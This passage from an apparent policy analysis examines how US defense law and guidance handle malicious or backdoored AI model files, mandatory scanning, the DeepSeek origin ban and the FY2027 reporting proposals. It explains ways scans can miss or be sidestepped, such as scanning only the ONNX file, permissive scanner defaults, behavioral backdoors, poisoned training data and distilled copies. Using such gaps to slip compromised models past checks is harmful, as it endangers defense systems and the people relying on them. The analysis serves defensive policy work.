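- Consider model scanners that look for malicious content and hidden payloads.
- Treat everything from the web as untrusted, even when it comes from a reputable source.

According to the guidance, safe formats and loading options "rarely have significant downsides". That is fair for a new model that already comes in safetensors, but it might not hold for the drone contractor, because PyTorch's weights-only loader tends to reject YOLO models.

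The agencies are more cautious about security tools, whose effectiveness "can be hard to verify". They tell users to assess a tool's reputation and effectiveness before relying on it. A large agency could do this, but a small contractor is unlikely to have thousands of malicious and harmless models to test with. Having one government laboratory test the main scanners and share the results would be more efficient, and the evaluation that section 1513 requires would be a good opportunity to do so.

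The guidance also suggests questions for vendors, including "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A vendor could truthfully answer that it scans every model, so the buyer should also ask which scanner it uses and what happens when a scan fails.

The agencies also want buyers to require an AI bill of materials. The US signatory is the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, so the Department has endorsed a measure the Army backed away from two years earlier.

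### Pressure to deploy within 30 days

The Department's leaders have meanwhile pushed for speed. In the January 2026 strategy memo, which set the target of deploying new models within 30 days of release, the Department of War (2026) wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

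The tailoring guide isn't a statute, and a policy under section 1512 wouldn't be one either. If that policy required a particular scan, the board could arguably waive the scan for a program on a tight schedule. It couldn't waive Congress's requirement for a policy that addresses serialization attacks.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast the memo with section 1513, which directs the Department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of reducing security risks. They expect the Department to favor speed and suggest that Congress may have to press it to take the risks seriously.

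A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, aims to speed up the adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, according to Mondaq. Basumallik and colleagues report that the memorandum gave them 120 days to update their purchasing processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. Section 1533 of the 2026 law requires a standard framework for assessing the Department's AI models, but it isn't due until June 2027.

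### Should scanning be mandatory?

Protect AI's proposal to require scans of every AI model in defense systems has clear advantages. A scan takes minutes, and free tools such as PickleScan probably catch most of the malicious files that ordinary attackers upload. A requirement would also cover programs that don't have an AI specialist or whose contracts don't mention model files.

The same tools can miss new attacks. Digregorio and colleagues' survey of practitioners suggests that officials might take a passed scan to mean that a model is safe. If they do, they may skip other checks, which would help a careful attacker.

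A scanning requirement could also become a formality. A contractor could comply with a badly worded rule by checking the ONNX file but never the original pickle, or by leaving a scanner on a default setting that lets flagged files through. Basumallik and colleagues raise a similar concern about another body created by the 2026 law, a committee on the future of AI, which they warn could "devolve into a box-checking exercise".

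Delay is a weaker objection. A scan adds almost no time to an authorization that can take months, although false alarms take longer to resolve. With a scanner like PickleScan, most programs would rarely have to investigate a false alarm, but a small contractor without anyone who can interpret one might still lose a week. Requiring a search for behavioral backdoors would cause much longer delays, because the search needs specialists and the tools for it are much less reliable.

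A law that named specific tools or file formats would be hard to keep current. Basumallik and colleagues make this point about technical standards in legislation generally, and PickleScan, for example, has frequent releases. Congress could instead require the scan and leave the details to the Department, which could update its technical rules every few months. The board couldn't then waive scanning altogether.

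A fairly short rule could avoid most of these problems:

- Scan every outside model, with its scripts and configuration files, before anyone loads it.
- Treat errors, skipped files and unfinished scans as failures.
- Record the file hashes and the scanner's version, date and settings.
- Require delivery in a format that can't call code, unless the program office approves a written exception.

Requiring a safe format would probably do more good than the scan. The rule still wouldn't address poisoned training data, and it couldn't cover hosted models.

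### The fiscal 2027 bill

Next year's defense bill may address some of this. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's draft from May 2026. The final text may differ, because the bill was apparently still open to changes in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees.

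**Faster deployment.** The draft would put the 30-day target into law for "enterprise AI platforms", meaning central services used across many parts of the Department, such as GenAI.mil. The target wouldn't apply to a detector for a single drone program. The draft's framework would have to include security tests, supply-chain risk assessments and a registry of each system's version history and security status. It would also have to fit with the policy and framework that the 2026 law requires. If that policy and framework aren't ready in time, the Department would have to build a fast approval process before deciding what it should check.

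The draft would also create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Contractors and subcontractors at every level could report problems in good faith without retaliation from the Department. One official would collect the reports, look for patterns and issue alerts. If a problem needed a department-wide response, the Department would have to confirm that the fix was in place before anyone kept using the system.

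This program could be very useful for model scanning. No published figures seem to exist on how many malicious models reach defense networks. The Department would have to give Congress an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and vulnerabilities. If one contractor found a malicious YOLO file, an alert could also warn others that had downloaded it.

It's unclear whether the definitions would cover a malicious file that a scanner stops before anyone loads it. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, could have caused significant harm, operates outside approved limits or performs badly, and here no AI system has done any of these things. The file might count as a vulnerability, which the draft defines as an exploitable weakness in an AI system or "related component". Congress could settle this by explicitly including malicious models that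 staff catch before use.

A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would cover companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to report any sabotage and tell the Department who can access their model weights. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

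These reports would be most useful for hosted models, but the Department would depend on the companies to notice problems and report them honestly. The drone contractor would almost certainly be too small for the bill to cover.

### What a ban by origin requires

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* instead excludes models based on who developed them. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the Department's systems and banned contractors from using it in their work for the Department. The term covers AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any entity that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least a 20% stake in.

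For other companies based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain US government lists, the Secretary only had to "consider" guidance excluding AI that poses a national security risk. If the Secretary issues such guidance, contractors must follow it too.

Section 1532's automatic ban applies only to DeepSeek and High Flyer, and the section defines companies from the four countries separately. A contractor could therefore apparently use a model from another Chinese developer, such as Baichuan, unless the Secretary has issued guidance against it. Some summaries make the ban sound broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems from all four countries, and the law firm Freshfields includes companies from those countries in its definition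 of covered AI.

Freshfields notes that complying with the ban requires research into an AI product's origins and ownership. A file scan can't replace that research. Suppose the drone contractor adds a small language model to turn detections into written reports, downloading it from an account with an American-sounding name. A scanner might find a developer's name in the metadata, but anyone can edit metadata. Comparing the model's weights with those DeepSeek has published may reveal a fine-tuned copy but not a distilled model.

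Even a clear match might not settle whether the ban applies. The ban covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor", but the section doesn't specify how much another company must change a DeepSeek model before it counts as that company's own. A contractor would be wise to avoid any model known to derive from DeepSeek's or ask the contracting officer for a written answer.

A scanner is even less able to detect who owns the company behind a model. If High Flyer bought a 20% stake in a small AI company, the ban would cover that company's AI even though its model files had not changed. To track ownership, a contractor needs corporate records, statements from its suppliers and a list of the models in each product, and it has to recheck them periodically.

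The ban also applies to some uses of AI that leave no model file to inspect. An engineer who asks DeepSeek's online chatbot to debug the detector's code could break the rule, even though the drone contains nothing made by DeepSeek. The contractor could block the site and train its staff. The record of AI models that the September software instruction requires would also help, if engineers fill it in honestly.

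The Secretary can waive the ban for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism, but must take the steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risk. A military laboratory that wants to study a DeepSeek model could, for example, scan the files and run the model on an isolated machine. Without a waiver, a DeepSeek model is banned even if a scan finds nothing malicious. Section 1532 also doesn't stop anyone from using a malicious model uploaded by an American.
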